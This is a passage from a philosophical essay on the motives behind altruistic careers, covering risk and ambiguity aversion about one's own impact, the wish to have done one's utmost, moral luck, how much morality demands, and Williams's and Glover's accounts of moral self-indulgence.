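How small depends on how cautious she is. Suppose she values each result at the square root of the difference she makes. A is then worth √10, and B is worth half of √(20 + *x*). She prefers A when √(20 + *x*) is less than 2√10, or √40, which means whenever *x* is below 20. (A footnote in the 2022 working paper mistakenly gives the limit as 2.5.) If *x* were 19, she would choose an even chance of 10 or 20 over an even chance of 10 or 39.

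### Two cautious altruists

The paper's other main argument is about what happens when several people reason this way. Rio and Renzo each choose between two ways of saving lives, Safe and Risky. Safe saves two people for certain but does a small harm, equivalent to the loss of *x* lives. Risky saves either four people or nobody, with equal chances. The two risks are linked so that if both men choose Risky, exactly one will succeed.

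Each man expects to save two lives with Risky and slightly fewer with Safe. But if both are cautious about their own contribution, and *x* is small enough, both will choose Safe. Together they then save the equivalent of 4 − 2*x* lives, when they could have saved four people for certain by both choosing Risky. On the square-root measure, they choose Safe whenever *x* is below 1. If *x* were 0.9, they would save the equivalent of 2.2 lives instead of four.

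Benevolent people can also produce bad results together, so the example proves little by itself. Two friends who want to meet for lunch may go to different restaurants because each guesses wrongly where the other will be. Greaves and colleagues reply that such failures come from mistaken beliefs, poor communication or disagreement about the facts. If everyone shares the same values and probabilities and maximises expected value, some combination of choices always has the highest expected value for all of them. Nobody has a reason to depart from it, and no other combination is certain to be better. Rio and Renzo agree about the facts, and each would choose Safe even if he knew what the other would do, so the bad result must come from what they want.

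The authors acknowledge a gap in that reply. Two people who care only about the world, but differ in how cautious they are about it, can also end up with a result that is certainly worse than another they could have reached. The authors answer that perhaps one of the pair is not truly benevolent, or perhaps failing to agree on a level of caution is more like failing to agree on the facts. Greaves mentions another doubt in her talk: neither Rio nor Renzo can make *both* of them choose differently. She thinks the coin example is harder to resist because only one person is choosing.

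Rio and Renzo could also avoid the problem by being cautious about what they achieve as a pair. But it is hard to say why the group should stop at two, and once it includes everyone, they are just being cautious about how the world goes.

### Why this motive leads people away from the campaign

Suppose that Evie must choose between the invented campaign and the vaccination job, and values results by the square root of the number of lives she saves. The job saves 40 people, so it is worth about 6.3. Making the difference in the campaign would save 8 billion people, which she values at about 89,000, but her chance of doing so is 1 in 100 million, so joining the campaign is worth about 0.0009. She therefore rates the job about 7,000 times as highly, although joining the campaign saves twice as many lives in expectation. She would even prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving one stranger, which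 is worth 0.001, to joining the campaign.

The square root represents a lot of caution, but Evie would take the job with much less. She would still take it if she raised the number of lives to the power of 0.95, which is close to counting them all equally.

Thinking as a group would not help much either. If the 1,000 campaigners were cautious about their joint achievement, they would compare saving 40,000 lives for certain through vaccination with a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 8 billion. On the square-root measure, vaccination would still be about 220 times as good.

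Daniel's motive is also about himself, but unlike Evie's, it gives him a reason to join the campaign. He wants to have tried, and if he joins he will have, whether or not the catastrophe comes. Evie wants to have succeeded, and she almost certainly wouldn't by joining.

This does not show that Evie makes the world worse by taking the job. Rio and Renzo's caution was certain to lead to more deaths because their risks cancel out, whereas the campaigners are all betting on the same event, so their risks do not. If the campaigners all took other jobs, by far the most likely result is that 40,000 more people would live.

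Whether Evie violates stochastic dominance depends on what she believes about the rest of the world. Hayley Clatterbuck wrote the main reply to the paper in 2024 for the Worldview Investigation Team (WIT) at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. She points out that, in the coin example, B dominates A only if the world would in any case be better on heads than on tails, by at least 10 units and at most 10 + *x*. She thinks people can watch for such cases, and that someone who funds malaria prevention rather than work on extinction risk is probably not choosing a dominated option.

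She may be too optimistic. Part of her argument is that an option cannot be dominated if its worst result is better than the other option's worst result and the background is independent of both. That is true if there is a limit to how bad the world could be. But Tarsney showed that without such a limit, the campaign can dominate the job when the background is uncertain enough. If we accept his picture of that uncertainty, Evie's choice is worse for the world in prospect. If not, we can criticise only Evie's attitude, which is not benevolent because it would lead her to make worse choices in other cases. Greaves and colleagues also recognise that people might favour global health for reasons unrelated to their own contribution, such as compassion or justice.

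### When the probabilities are unknown

Another reason some people avoid work on catastrophes is that nobody knows how much it helps. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion* and illustrate it with two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black, while the other holds red and black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins.

Charities that distribute bednets can run randomised trials. In her talk, Greaves says that when she tries to estimate how much a donation to AI safety would change the chance of disaster, she feels she is making up a number. Her paper applies the point to man-made dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but notes that evidence constrains the estimates for asteroids much better.

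Here too, the aversion to uncertainty counts against such work only if the uncertainty is about one's own contribution. The risk of extinction is already very uncertain, and there is no particular reason to think that working to reduce it makes humanity's prospects *more* uncertain.

The paper's example of an election shows how this could affect an advocate. After the vote, Catalina can improve the nation's welfare in proportion to the strength of her relationship with the winning party. She has to build that relationship beforehand, without reliable odds on the result. If she wants to be sure of her own influence, she will befriend both parties, but if she wants the nation to be safe from a bad result, she will tend to concentrate on the party likely to govern worse, because her help would matter most under that party.

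Ambiguity aversion can also lead a group to save fewer lives. Suppose one ball is drawn from each of two urns, and Bussaba and Rochana each bet on an urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves 12. If both women bet on the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they should both choose the unknown urn and save 12 people for certain. But if each thinks her chance of winning there could be anything from 40% to 60%, and assumes the worst, she will expect to save 4.8 lives with the unknown urn and 5 with the known one. Both will then choose the known urn and save only 10 people.

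The authors find no matching violation of stochastic dominance in this case, so the argument against ambiguity aversion relies only on group examples. In her talk, Greaves accepts that ambiguity aversion may therefore be easier to defend than risk aversion.

### The wish for a meaningful life

Many people still feel drawn to Evie's choice after hearing these arguments. Greaves and colleagues suggest that they really want their own lives to be meaningful. If Evie's money saves children from malaria, she has done something significant with her life. If she gives it to prevent extinction and the gift changes nothing, she may feel that her sacrifice was wasted. Monton also uses this thought to argue against maximising expected value.

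The authors object that this wish is incoherent for the people who usually have it, not that it is wrong in general. They don't assume that only consequences matter, and they leave room for moral concerns other than benevolence. But Evie set out to be benevolent and hoped to find meaning that way. Once she learns that her caution conflicts with benevolence, she can hardly think that this caution makes her life more meaningful than real benevolence would. The authors call the result a "semi-egoistic halfway house", and compare their objection to the philosopher Jon Elster's similar complaint about people who give for the pleasure of giving.

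This objection works against someone who thinks that meaning comes from being benevolent, but Evie might think that it comes from benevolence that succeeds. A doctor who spends 30 years on a vaccine that fails may be as admirable as one whose vaccine works, and still have reason to envy her. Evie can coherently want the second doctor's life, as long as she admits that she is choosing it partly for her own sake. The objection does not apply to Daniel, since he never claimed to be acting only for the good of the world.

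Clatterbuck offers several reasons to think that making a difference has moral value of its own. One is that people care about actual results as well as probabilities. If Sam and Pam both drive home drunk and only Pam hits a child, most people judge Pam more harshly, although both took the same risk. Good luck seems to matter too, since people give more credit for a rescue that works than for one that could have worked but failed.

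A commenter objected with the case of a person who pushes a paramedic aside to save the patient himself, less competently. Clatterbuck agreed that this was a very difficult objection. She suggested that what matters may be that *someone* makes a difference. This answers the objection, but it also removes Evie's reason to be cautious about her own share.

Clatterbuck's example of a philanthropist called Jane is more persuasive. Jane moves millions of dollars from feeding malnourished children to improving conditions on insect farms, although she puts the chance that the insects can feel anything at 1%. People who object that she has almost certainly wasted the money are not worried about whether Jane's life has meaning or whether their own contributions matter. So a dislike of futile effort need not be about oneself. It could apply to humanity as a whole, and Clatterbuck thinks it would be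 a tragic waste if everyone's resources went to preventing a disaster that was never going to happen.

She also notes that "making a difference" could mean changing the *chance* of a good outcome. In that sense each member of the campaign is certain to make a difference, because each lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million whether or not the catastrophe was coming. Work on the insect farms makes no difference even in this sense if insects feel nothing. Someone who would be satisfied with having made the world slightly safer can therefore want to make a difference and still join the campaign. Evie could not, because she wants people to be alive thanks to her.

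Clatterbuck's remaining defence is practical. People know much more about the effects of their own actions than about how much good the universe contains, so they might do more good by making a reliable contribution. She doubts that this often works. Any one person's contribution is tiny compared with everything else that affects how the world goes, so they have little reason to be cautious with it, just as a millionaire has little reason to be cautious about a $10 bet.

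### What counts as doing nothing

All these comparisons require a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the advice. Evie measured the campaign and the job against doing neither. If she is already a member of the campaign and treats staying as the baseline, leaving would almost certainly save 40 people but have a 1 in 100 million chance of causing 8 billion deaths. If she is averse to risk in the difference she makes, she will stay, although the same attitude would keep a newcomer from joining.

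In *Better difference-making views*, St. Jules (2024) objects to this bias towards the status quo and adds that difference-making risk aversion can discourage people from doing anything at all. Suppose that a tornado is equally likely whether or not someone acts, but that her acting changes the circumstances in which it would strike. Acting then has some chance of preventing a tornado and the same chance of causing one. A cautious person gives more weight to the tornado she might cause, so she does nothing, even though this doesn't make a tornado any less likely. Almost any large project has unpredictable side effects of this kind.

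One of several repairs he proposes is to rank each option's possible results from worst to best, then compare worst with worst and best with best. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 or 10, A gives 10 or 20, and B gives 10 or 20 + *x*. The agent now counts A as adding 10 in both comparisons, and B as adding 10 in the worst case and 10 + *x* in the best, so she correctly chooses B. But this repair makes her sensitive to uncertainty about people she cannot affect, which brings back Tarsney's argument for long shots.

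Another repair is to treat every option as the baseline in turn. St. Jules compares saving one life for certain with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. Measured against the long shot, the safe option has a small chance of saving almost a million fewer lives, and a cautious person gives that loss great weight. He concludes that some versions of this method would favour long shots even more than expected value does. People who adopted difference-making risk aversion to avoid working on unlikely catastrophes would then need another reason not to work on them.

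### Warm glow and impact

Economists have studied similar motives among donors. If people gave to charity only because they wanted the cause to have enough money, each extra pound from the government would lead them to give a pound less. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, found this prediction implausible. He proposed that people also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called a *warm glow*, so they do not regard someone else's gift as a full substitute for their own.

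In *A theory of impact philanthropy*, Duncan (2004) modelled "impact philanthropists", donors who want to make a difference personally. Greaves and colleagues quote his remark that an impact philanthropist "cannot enjoy saving children if the children save themselves". Other people's gifts can make giving less satisfying for these donors, because those gifts leave less for each donor to achieve. Cooperation among such donors can therefore reduce the total they give. Duncan also predicted a conflict with charities, which prefer to spread a gift across many goods, while the donor wants it to pay for something specific.

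The three motives would lead to different reactions if a government announced that it would take over all the campaign's work and do it just as well. Ruth would be pleased and take the vaccination job. A donor who gives for the warm glow would feel much the same about giving as before, as long as there was still something to give to. An impact philanthropist would feel that the government had taken something from her.

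One experiment offers some evidence about which motive is strongest. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give*, measured how far participants cut their own gifts when others gave more, both when others were giving little and when they were giving a lot. As Andreoni's theory predicts, participants cut their gifts by a smaller proportion when others were already giving a lot. But the warm glow was weak, and Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues concluded that concern for the recipients explained most of the giving.

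That is encouraging for people who hope that donors are benevolent, but a small gift in an experiment is very different from a career, and the test was not designed to detect Duncan's motive. Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2018), in *Impure Impact Giving*, studied larger, real donations and modeled donors who distinguish between their own gift and the matching money it attracts. A purely benevolent donor would care only about the total. Their estimates were inconsistent with the existing models of giving, so real donors may not fit any of these types neatly.

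People also seem to care about what share of a problem they solve. *Pseudoinefficacy*, a paper on why people help some victims and not others, describes an earlier study in which participants thought more highly of a programme that saved two lives a year when four people were at risk than when 1,700 were. Someone who feels this way will get little satisfaction from the campaign, because each member removes only one hundred-thousandth of the risk.

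## What it means to have done one's utmost

Daniel's wish to have done all he could looks easier to satisfy than Evie's wish to have succeeded. Doing one's utmost means making the greatest effort that others could reasonably ask, whether or not it succeeds. But people who claim to have done their utmost may mean that they made the best choice given the evidence they had, that they could not have worked harder, or that nobody can blame them.

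An official can choose well, work hard or avoid blame without doing the other two. Imagine three officials in different countries, each choosing an antiviral drug to stockpile against a pandemic. Amara spends an afternoon reading the trial results and correctly concludes that a new drug is the best bet. She buys it, but the virus that arrives happens to resist it, and the newspapers call her reckless. Boris works until midnight for a year on warehouses and delivery routes but never reads the trials, so he buys a drug that anyone who had read them would reject. Clara, who goes home at five every day, reads the trials and thinks the new drug is better, but she buys an older one because it is on an international list and no inquiry would criticise her for following the list.

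Amara did what was best given her evidence, Boris made the maximum effort, and Clara put herself beyond reproach, but each did only one of the three.

Daniel isn't seeking a reputation, so he must care about the blame he deserves rather than the blame he gets. He would not want to be Clara, who deserves some blame because she bought a drug she thought was worse. Amara seems to have done nothing to deserve any, unless bad luck can make a person blameworthy.

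### Luck and effort

The case for treating effort as a justification begins with the role of luck in outcomes. Daniel mostly controls how hard he works, but whether a campaign prevents a pandemic depends on the virus, the government and thousands of other people. Kant held that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing, and would still "sparkle like a jewel in its own right". In the same passage, which Nagel (1979) quotes at length in *Moral Luck*, Kant says that a good will must do more than wish and has to summon "all the means in our power".

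The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) calls the underlying idea the Control Principle: we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. If a woman steps on your toes, you stop blaming her once you learn that someone pushed her. By the same principle, nobody could blame Daniel for a pandemic he had no way to stop.

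This matters a great deal for work on unlikely disasters, because most of that work will look wasted if we judge it by results. But Ruth can make the same complaint, since the expected value of her work, like the effort Daniel puts into his, doesn't depend on how things turn out. The argument from luck is therefore no reason to prefer his standard to hers.

Nagel also doubts that anyone can escape luck by choosing carefully. He denies that some decision must be safe from reproach whatever happens. The Decembrists, who persuaded Russian troops to revolt against the tsar in 1825, would have been heroes if they had won. Because they lost, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments the troops suffered. If the American Revolution had ended in bloodshed and worse repression, Washington and Jefferson would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves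 for what they had brought on their compatriots.

A campaigner is in less danger of this than a revolutionary, because a campaign that merely fails leaves the world much as it would have been anyway. But she is still at risk if her work could do harm. If she persuaded a government to fund research on dangerous viruses and one escaped from the laboratory, it would hardly be enough for her to say she had done her best.

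According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much someone is responsible for from how blameworthy they are. He thinks an assassin who misses through bad luck is as much to blame as one who hits his target, though only the second is responsible for a death. On this view, Amara is responsible for a useless stockpile but no more blameworthy than if the drug had worked.

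Experiments suggest that many people agree with him when they see both cases together. Kneer and Machery showed participants pairs of stories that differed only in how they ended, and most participants blamed the two people equally. Participants who read only one story blamed the person more if it ended badly, almost entirely because they assumed the person had been more careless. This finding weakens Clatterbuck's argument from Sam and Pam, the two drunk drivers. It also suggests that being beyond reproach is hard in practice, because after a real pandemic the public would see only one ending and might well infer that the people who had prepared for it were negligent.

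Effort depends on luck too. Health, temperament and money all affect how hard a person can work, and nobody chooses all of these. Daniel can claim at most that he has more control over his effort than over his success. A fair standard would also have to be lower for a campaigner with a chronic illness than for one without.

### From blameless to right

Even if Daniel is beyond reproach in every sense, it does not follow that pandemics were the right thing for him to work on. He could have been just as blameless in the vaccination programme or as a conscientious nurse. Since he would be blameless in so many careers, he can't use blamelessness to choose between them.

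Whether an act was right doesn't settle whether the person is to blame for it, partly because "right" has several meanings. Mason (2017), in *Do the Right Thing*, distinguishes what would in fact be best, what a reasonable person would do given the uncertainty, and what someone ought to do from her own point of view. She illustrates the first two with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows one of the other two would in fact be best.

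Blame is most closely connected with the third meaning. Metapsychology's *Ways to be Blameworthy*, a review of Mason's later book, points out that if "right" means what an ideally rational person would do, someone can act rightly in a blameworthy way and wrongly in a praiseworthy way. For example, a campaigner who reasons badly but sincerely may deserve praise for work she should not be doing.

Mason takes the third meaning to be that people ought to try to do well by morality. She thinks of trying as a continuing project, like trying to be a good parent, so following one's first impression is not enough. Trying includes looking for information, taking advice and staying alert to the chance of being wrong. Boris would fail this test because he never read the trials. Daniel may fail it too, since he stayed in his job after seeing convincing evidence that the vaccination post would do more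 good.

Daniel can say that he did all he could about pandemics, but whether he did all he could depends on what he was trying to achieve. Ruth may have done all she could to save lives by leaving, though she did nothing more about pandemics. Daniel needs a reason why doing all he could about pandemics matters more than doing all he could to save lives, and having worked blamelessly on pandemics is not one.

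He might argue instead that the choice is his to make, and that since nobody could have blamed him for taking an ordinary office job, nobody can blame him for doing something better. Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), rejects a similar inference about charity, arguing that it may be wrong to give money to the less effective of two charities even if it is permissible to keep it. In a common example that Pummer cites, $40,000 can either train one guide dog for a blind person in the United States or help 2,000 blind people elsewhere.

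A donor could do wrong by giving to the worse of two charities, even if she would have done nothing wrong by keeping the money. Many people will find this odd, but keeping the money benefits her, while choosing the worse charity costs her as much as choosing the better one. Whether this applies to Daniel depends on what he would have to give up to move. If both jobs were equally hard, well paid and close to his family, staying would mean saving fewer people without sparing himself anything. If he had to leave his children to work abroad, he would have a better excuse for staying.

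### Trying to try

Yudkowsky's *Trying to Try* (2008) argues that when people's real aim is to have tried their hardest, "almost any effort will serve" to convince them that they have. Someone who sets out to flip a switch makes the plan most likely to flip it and carries it out, whereas someone who only wants to *try* to flip it needs no more than a plan that might work.

His example is a person who wants to try to make a million dollars. He has one dollar left after buying lunch, so he spends it on a lottery ticket. He will almost certainly not win, but he did try. He even used all his available resources, because he had decided beforehand that the lunch money was not available. If anyone doubts that this was the best plan, the ticket buyer can compare it with a worse one.

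Someone who wanted to make the million dollars would have asked what it takes, and the answer might be three times their life savings. Yudkowsky takes this idea from a Steven Brust novel in which one character tells another to stop asking what he could do and ask "what needs to be done". A campaigner who asks only what she can do may write another report because she knows how to write reports. If she asked what is needed, she might discover that nobody in her organisation has ever spoken to the finance ministry.

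An obvious reply is that nobody can do more than try. People who work on pandemics can't decide that there will be none. Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, support this reply with an argument about decision theory. Some theorists hold that something is an option for a person only if she can't try to do it and fail. Making a million dollars fails this test, but trying to make it passes, because in the most permissive sense of "try", trying to try to do something is the same as trying to do it.

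If Holguín and Lederman are right, Yudkowsky's contrast between trying and trying to try does not hold in the permissive sense of "try". But this doesn't help Daniel much, because trying in that sense requires so little. A person who bought tickets to Nepal and then had to cancel the trip would count as having tried to climb Everest. Holguín and Lederman recognise that people also use the word in a more demanding sense, as when they tell someone to "actually try". Daniel presumably wants to have tried in that sense.

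Their paper also contains an apparent counterexample to Yudkowsky. In it, you are playing chess against a much stronger friend who will almost certainly win. Losing would devastate him, but so would noticing that you weren't trying your hardest, and he always notices. You don't want to win, yet you have good reason to play as well as you can. So a person can make a real effort for the sake of having made it.

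This works because the friend is a strict judge. Daniel has to judge himself, and he would like a favourable verdict. Yudkowsky's argument therefore succeeds against a lax standard and explains why people who want to have tried are likely to adopt one, but it does not refute the motive itself. If Daniel holds himself to a strict standard, such as Kant's requirement to summon every means in one's power, he must keep asking which plan has the best chance of preventing a pandemic. Within his chosen field, he will then look for the same things as someone who wants only the result.

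Readers of *Trying to Try* also defended more limited efforts. One had tried to become a historian and failed, then tried to become a mathematician and succeeded. He thought it would have been foolish to give up sleep for history. Another tries plans he expects to fail because he learns from how they fail. Both replies are sensible, but neither man claims to have done his utmost.

Yudkowsky's advice, "Win, or fail", can also be dangerous. If Jill counted only a complete cure as winning, she would pick B or C and have an even chance of killing her patient. The advice is also hard to follow when winning looks almost impossible, a situation he later addressed in an essay known as "Death with Dignity".

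### Anticipated regret

Daniel might explain his choice by saying that he would never forgive himself if he left and the pandemic came. If he means only that he would feel terrible, that matters little compared with other people's lives, and a pill could remove the feeling. But he may mean that he would be *right* to reproach himself. Nagel points out that people can often foresee how such a verdict will depend on the outcome. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as she races upstairs, that if the baby has drowned she has done something awful, and if not she has merely been careless.

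Daniel can work out in advance how reasonable his regret would be. In the campaign example, the catastrophe has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and his joining would prevent it with a probability of 1 in 100 million. If he stayed out and it happened, there would be only about a 1 in 100,000 chance that joining would have prevented it, so he would almost certainly be wrong to think he could have stopped it. It would be true that he hadn't tried, but regretting that only repeats the wish he started with.

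He could instead follow *minimax regret*, the decision theorists' rule of choosing the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. His worst possible regret is failing to save 8 billion people if he takes the vaccination job, and failing to save 40 if he joins the campaign. The rule therefore favors joining, but it would still do so if the chance of success were a trillion times smaller, and it would also favor paying the mugger in Yudkowsky's example.

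The natural correction is to weight each regret by its probability. If Daniel regrets every life he fails to save equally, minimising expected regret always leads to the same choice as maximising expected lives saved, which is Ruth's calculation. In practice, he would regret some deaths more than others. He would remember a pandemic for the rest of his life, but he would never learn the names of the 40 people who died because he didn't take the other job. Anticipated regret is therefore a poor guide, although it can usefully remind people of a danger they would rather not think about.

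Doing one's utmost also cannot guarantee a life without regret. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called *agent-regret*, which a bystander does not feel, and we would think it strange if he felt nothing. A campaigner whose blameless mistake led to deaths would probably feel the same.

### How much the utmost can demand

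A strict standard avoids the problem of the lottery ticket, but there may be no limit to what it demands. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything nearly as morally significant. His example, which Pummer retells in *Risky Giving*, is a child drowning in a shallow pond. When everyone's life is at stake, it is hard to think of anything too important for a campaigner to give up. The blog post *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024) describes the result as "the total subjugation of all other values".

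With the invented figures, the demands grow quickly. If Daniel works 2,000 hours a year for the decade and every hour contributes equally to his 80 expected lives, he saves one life in expectation for every 250 hours. Working an extra five-hour evening each week would save about one more person a year in expectation, so how could he justify staying at home?

He could say that he needs rest to work well, and exhausted campaigners do often quit. But this justifies only as much rest as improves his work. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* objects that this argument offers even less relief if the danger is close, since there is little time for rest to improve his work. The post also describes as bleak the idea of valuing friendship and love for their effect on productivity.

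Samuel Scheffler answers that people may give their own interests extra weight. If Daniel may count his own life as heavily as 1,000 strangers' lives, then saving one expected life is worth giving up about a month of his own. He may keep his evenings if a year of them matters more to him than that month. This limit is demanding but tolerable.

The limit disappears when Daniel counts future people. Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* assumes that 10¹⁶ people could live if humanity avoids extinction. One campaigner's share of the reduction in risk, 1 in 100 million, is then worth 100 million lives. Daniel could refuse to die for it only if he valued his own life at more than 100 million times a stranger's. On estimates that include settling other planets, that multiple can exceed 10²⁰. If he valued his life that highly, he would have no duty to accept even a 1 in 10 billion risk of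 death, far smaller than the risk of driving to the supermarket, to save everyone now alive.

Liam Murphy and Jonathan Cohen propose a different limit. They think people need to do only their fair share, meaning what they would have to do if everyone else helped too. For global poverty, that share would be modest because the work would soon be finished. Mogensen argues that cooperation has the opposite effect when the whole future is at stake. If later generations also guard against extinction, humanity will probably last longer, which makes it more important to survive this century.

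That objection has less force if Daniel counts only people now alive, since with enough helpers each might have little to do. But the fair-share view implies that if two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, Daniel may save one child and leave the other because he has done his half, which is hard to believe.

Elizabeth Ashford, by contrast, accepts that morality is extremely demanding. She thinks this is because the world is in a constant emergency, and that the demands might be as great in wartime. A campaigner who thinks catastrophe is close may find this convincing. Mogensen replies with an economic model in which there is no emergency and everyone in a generation is equally rich. The share of output that people should save for their descendants is (*r* − *δ*)/*ηr*, where *r* is the return on capital, *δ* is the chance of extinction in each period, and *η* measures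 how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With *r* at 4%, *δ* at 0.1% and *η* at 1, they should save 97.5%.

Another defence of strict demands is that lenient moral theories are demanding too. David Sobel argues that if a theory lets the rich keep their money, the poor bear the burden. Mogensen thinks this argument fails for most future people, because if we act differently, different people will be born, and those who do live can't complain that we made them worse off. The argument does apply to the campaign, because a pandemic could kill people who are alive today, and they would bear the burden of Daniel's free evenings.

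Many philosophers would accept that people may give some priority to their own projects, as long as this freedom shrinks when more is at stake. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* imagines a person devoted to music who could save someone from drowning by pressing a button, but doesn't bother because it would do nothing for music. It would be absurd if a limit on what morality demands excused him. The essay defends the modest principle that when the stakes are very high and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

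Charlotte Unruh, whom *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* quotes, denies even this. She argues that the good we could do for others does not always create a duty that we need an excuse to escape. If she is right, others may be entitled to ask very little of Daniel, and he could do his utmost without giving up a single evening. That would probably not satisfy him. In Mason (2019), acting wrongly means failing to try hard enough, and Daniel wants to know how much effort would be enough if the people he might have saved asked him.

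## When concern for one's own virtue becomes a fault

Suppose Daniel works as hard as anyone could ask. A colleague might still complain that he thinks too much about himself, because a pandemic would kill other people and he is worrying about what he will be able to say for himself when it comes. Philosophers have mostly discussed this complaint about people who refuse to do something terrible even though refusing will make things worse.

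The best-known example is in Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams 1973), a debate about the view that people ought to do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Jim, who is in South America to study plants, walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers, as a privilege to a guest, to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty. He can't overpower the soldiers, and the villagers are begging him to accept.

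Someone might tell Jim that it would be self-indulgent to be squeamish when nineteen lives are at stake. Williams found this appeal powerful but thought it settled nothing. If Jim's horror expresses a belief that killing is wrong, he needs to know whether that belief is correct in this case, and calling him squeamish doesn't help him find out. If he already sees the horror as just an unpleasant feeling, he doesn't need anyone to point out that nineteen lives matter more. Williams supposed that Jim should probably shoot.

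### The Solzhenitsyn principle

The philosopher Jonathan Glover pressed this complaint in a 1975 essay, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003). The essay is about the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will". A scientist who works on chemical weapons can offer this excuse, and he may be right that the research would go ahead without him. Glover thinks there are often good answers to it. The scientist could make such work a little less respectable among his colleagues by refusing it, and he could look for something more useful to do. He could also lose the self-respect that moral conduct depends on if he took the job. But a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other offer might do more good by accepting.

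If he still refuses, he may be relying on what Glover calls the *Solzhenitsyn principle*. In his *Nobel Lecture* (Solzhenitsyn Center), the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn says that an ordinary brave man in a society built on lies can refuse to take part in them. Lies may come into the world and even rule it, but "only not through me".

Someone can hold the principle without believing that any act is wrong regardless of its results. He can condemn chemical weapons because of what they do to people, and also refuse to be the one who develops them. Glover objects that when a refusal makes the overall result worse, the person who refuses keeps his hands clean while others will probably suffer for it. He also thinks the principle assumes that causing a harm is worse than letting it happen. Even if the soldiers were going to shoot only one villager, the principle would require Jim to let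 a soldier do it, though the same man would die either way.

Glover accuses people who value their own purity this highly of being possessive about their virtue. He illustrates this with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire after her death. She once gave a beggar an onion, so God lets her guardian angel hold out the onion and pull her to paradise by it. Other sinners grab hold of her to get out too. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

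Solzhenitsyn himself wanted at least some people to do more than avoid taking part in wrongdoing. In his lecture, immediately after the words that Glover made into a principle, Solzhenitsyn adds that writers and artists can defeat the lie as well as stay out of it.

Glover does not condemn everyone who refuses. If Jim said that he couldn't bring himself to shoot, his revulsion would be admirable but too strong. If he said that he had read Williams and must preserve his integrity even if nineteen more people died as a result, he would be like the woman with the onion. The villagers would die in both cases, so the two refusals differ in what Jim was thinking about.

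### Caring about one's own caring

Williams examined this difference in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (Williams 1981), where he asks what must be true of people who deserve to be accused of the fault he calls *moral self-indulgence*. He considers only cases like Jim's, where it is beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to the worse result. Opponents of utilitarianism sometimes object that men who make threats can't be relied on to keep their promises, which Williams calls a cop-out. If the captain breaks his word after Jim has shot one villager, twenty people die, as they would have if Jim had refused.

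Williams uses two cases to show that acting against the general welfare is neither sufficient nor necessary for self-indulgence. If "self-indulgent" just meant that someone had knowingly acted against the general welfare for moral reasons, it would add nothing to the utilitarian's view that he had acted wrongly. In the first case, a man dies courageously attempting what he takes to be his duty, although the project was bad for the general welfare. He may be rash or foolish, but he isn't self-indulgent, perhaps partly because he lost so much himself. In the second, a man abandons someone who depends on him because he can serve the general welfare better elsewhere. A utilitarian may approve, yet the man could be self-indulgent.

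Williams says that a person can act honourably for people he can't identify, such as the inhabitants of a town he has never visited, or future people whom he protects from radiation. So the second man need not be at fault for caring little about anyone in particular. He goes wrong if his image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian moves him more than other people's welfare does.

Other motives can go wrong in the same way. Tristan may act out of love for Isolde, or because he wants to be a great Tristan. Even a selfish man may act from an idea of himself as selfish. This might make him "a bit grander", in Williams's words, but it is unlikely to make him nicer.

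Williams accepts some kinds of self-awareness. A woman can know that she is generous without acting on that thought, and a frightened person may find it helpful to remember that she is brave. Someone can also ask what a generous person would do, and then do it. Williams finds this an odd way to decide but not a self-indulgent one, because she is thinking about an imaginary person's generosity. A self-indulgent person thinks about expressing her own generosity instead of about what is needed, and she enjoys having expressed it, while a generous person enjoys the thought of how things will be once she has helped.

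Because the two people attend to different things, they will sometimes act differently. Someone who visits a sick friend to be a good friend may stay too long, while someone who is thinking about the friend will notice that he is tired. This is also why Williams treats a personal sacrifice as evidence against the charge. A man can admire his own virtue while making a sacrifice, but he is less likely to do so when the sacrifice is large.

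### Integrity and "not through me"

Glover's imaginary Jim says he must keep his integrity. Williams agrees that this thought would be suspect, but denies that people with integrity characteristically have it. Integrity does not give people a motive, as generosity does, or help them act on motives they already have, as courage does. Someone shows integrity when he acts from the motives that are most deeply his own, and those motives are about things other than integrity. If he tried to act from integrity itself, he would have nothing to think about except himself. For the same reason, parents cannot teach integrity directly, though they can bring up a child to care about something and to have the strength to live by it.

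Williams's treatment of "not through me" is similar. The phrase mentions the speaker but expresses no motive of its own, so anyone who says it must have some other reason for refusing. He may be afraid of being tainted, which can be a form of cowardice. He may be too proud to let anyone push him into the act, but pride alone would be a poor reason when innocent people will die. Or he may hate killing and refuse to let another man's threats turn him into a killer. Williams sees nothing self-indulgent in that last refusal, though it may still be the wrong decision.

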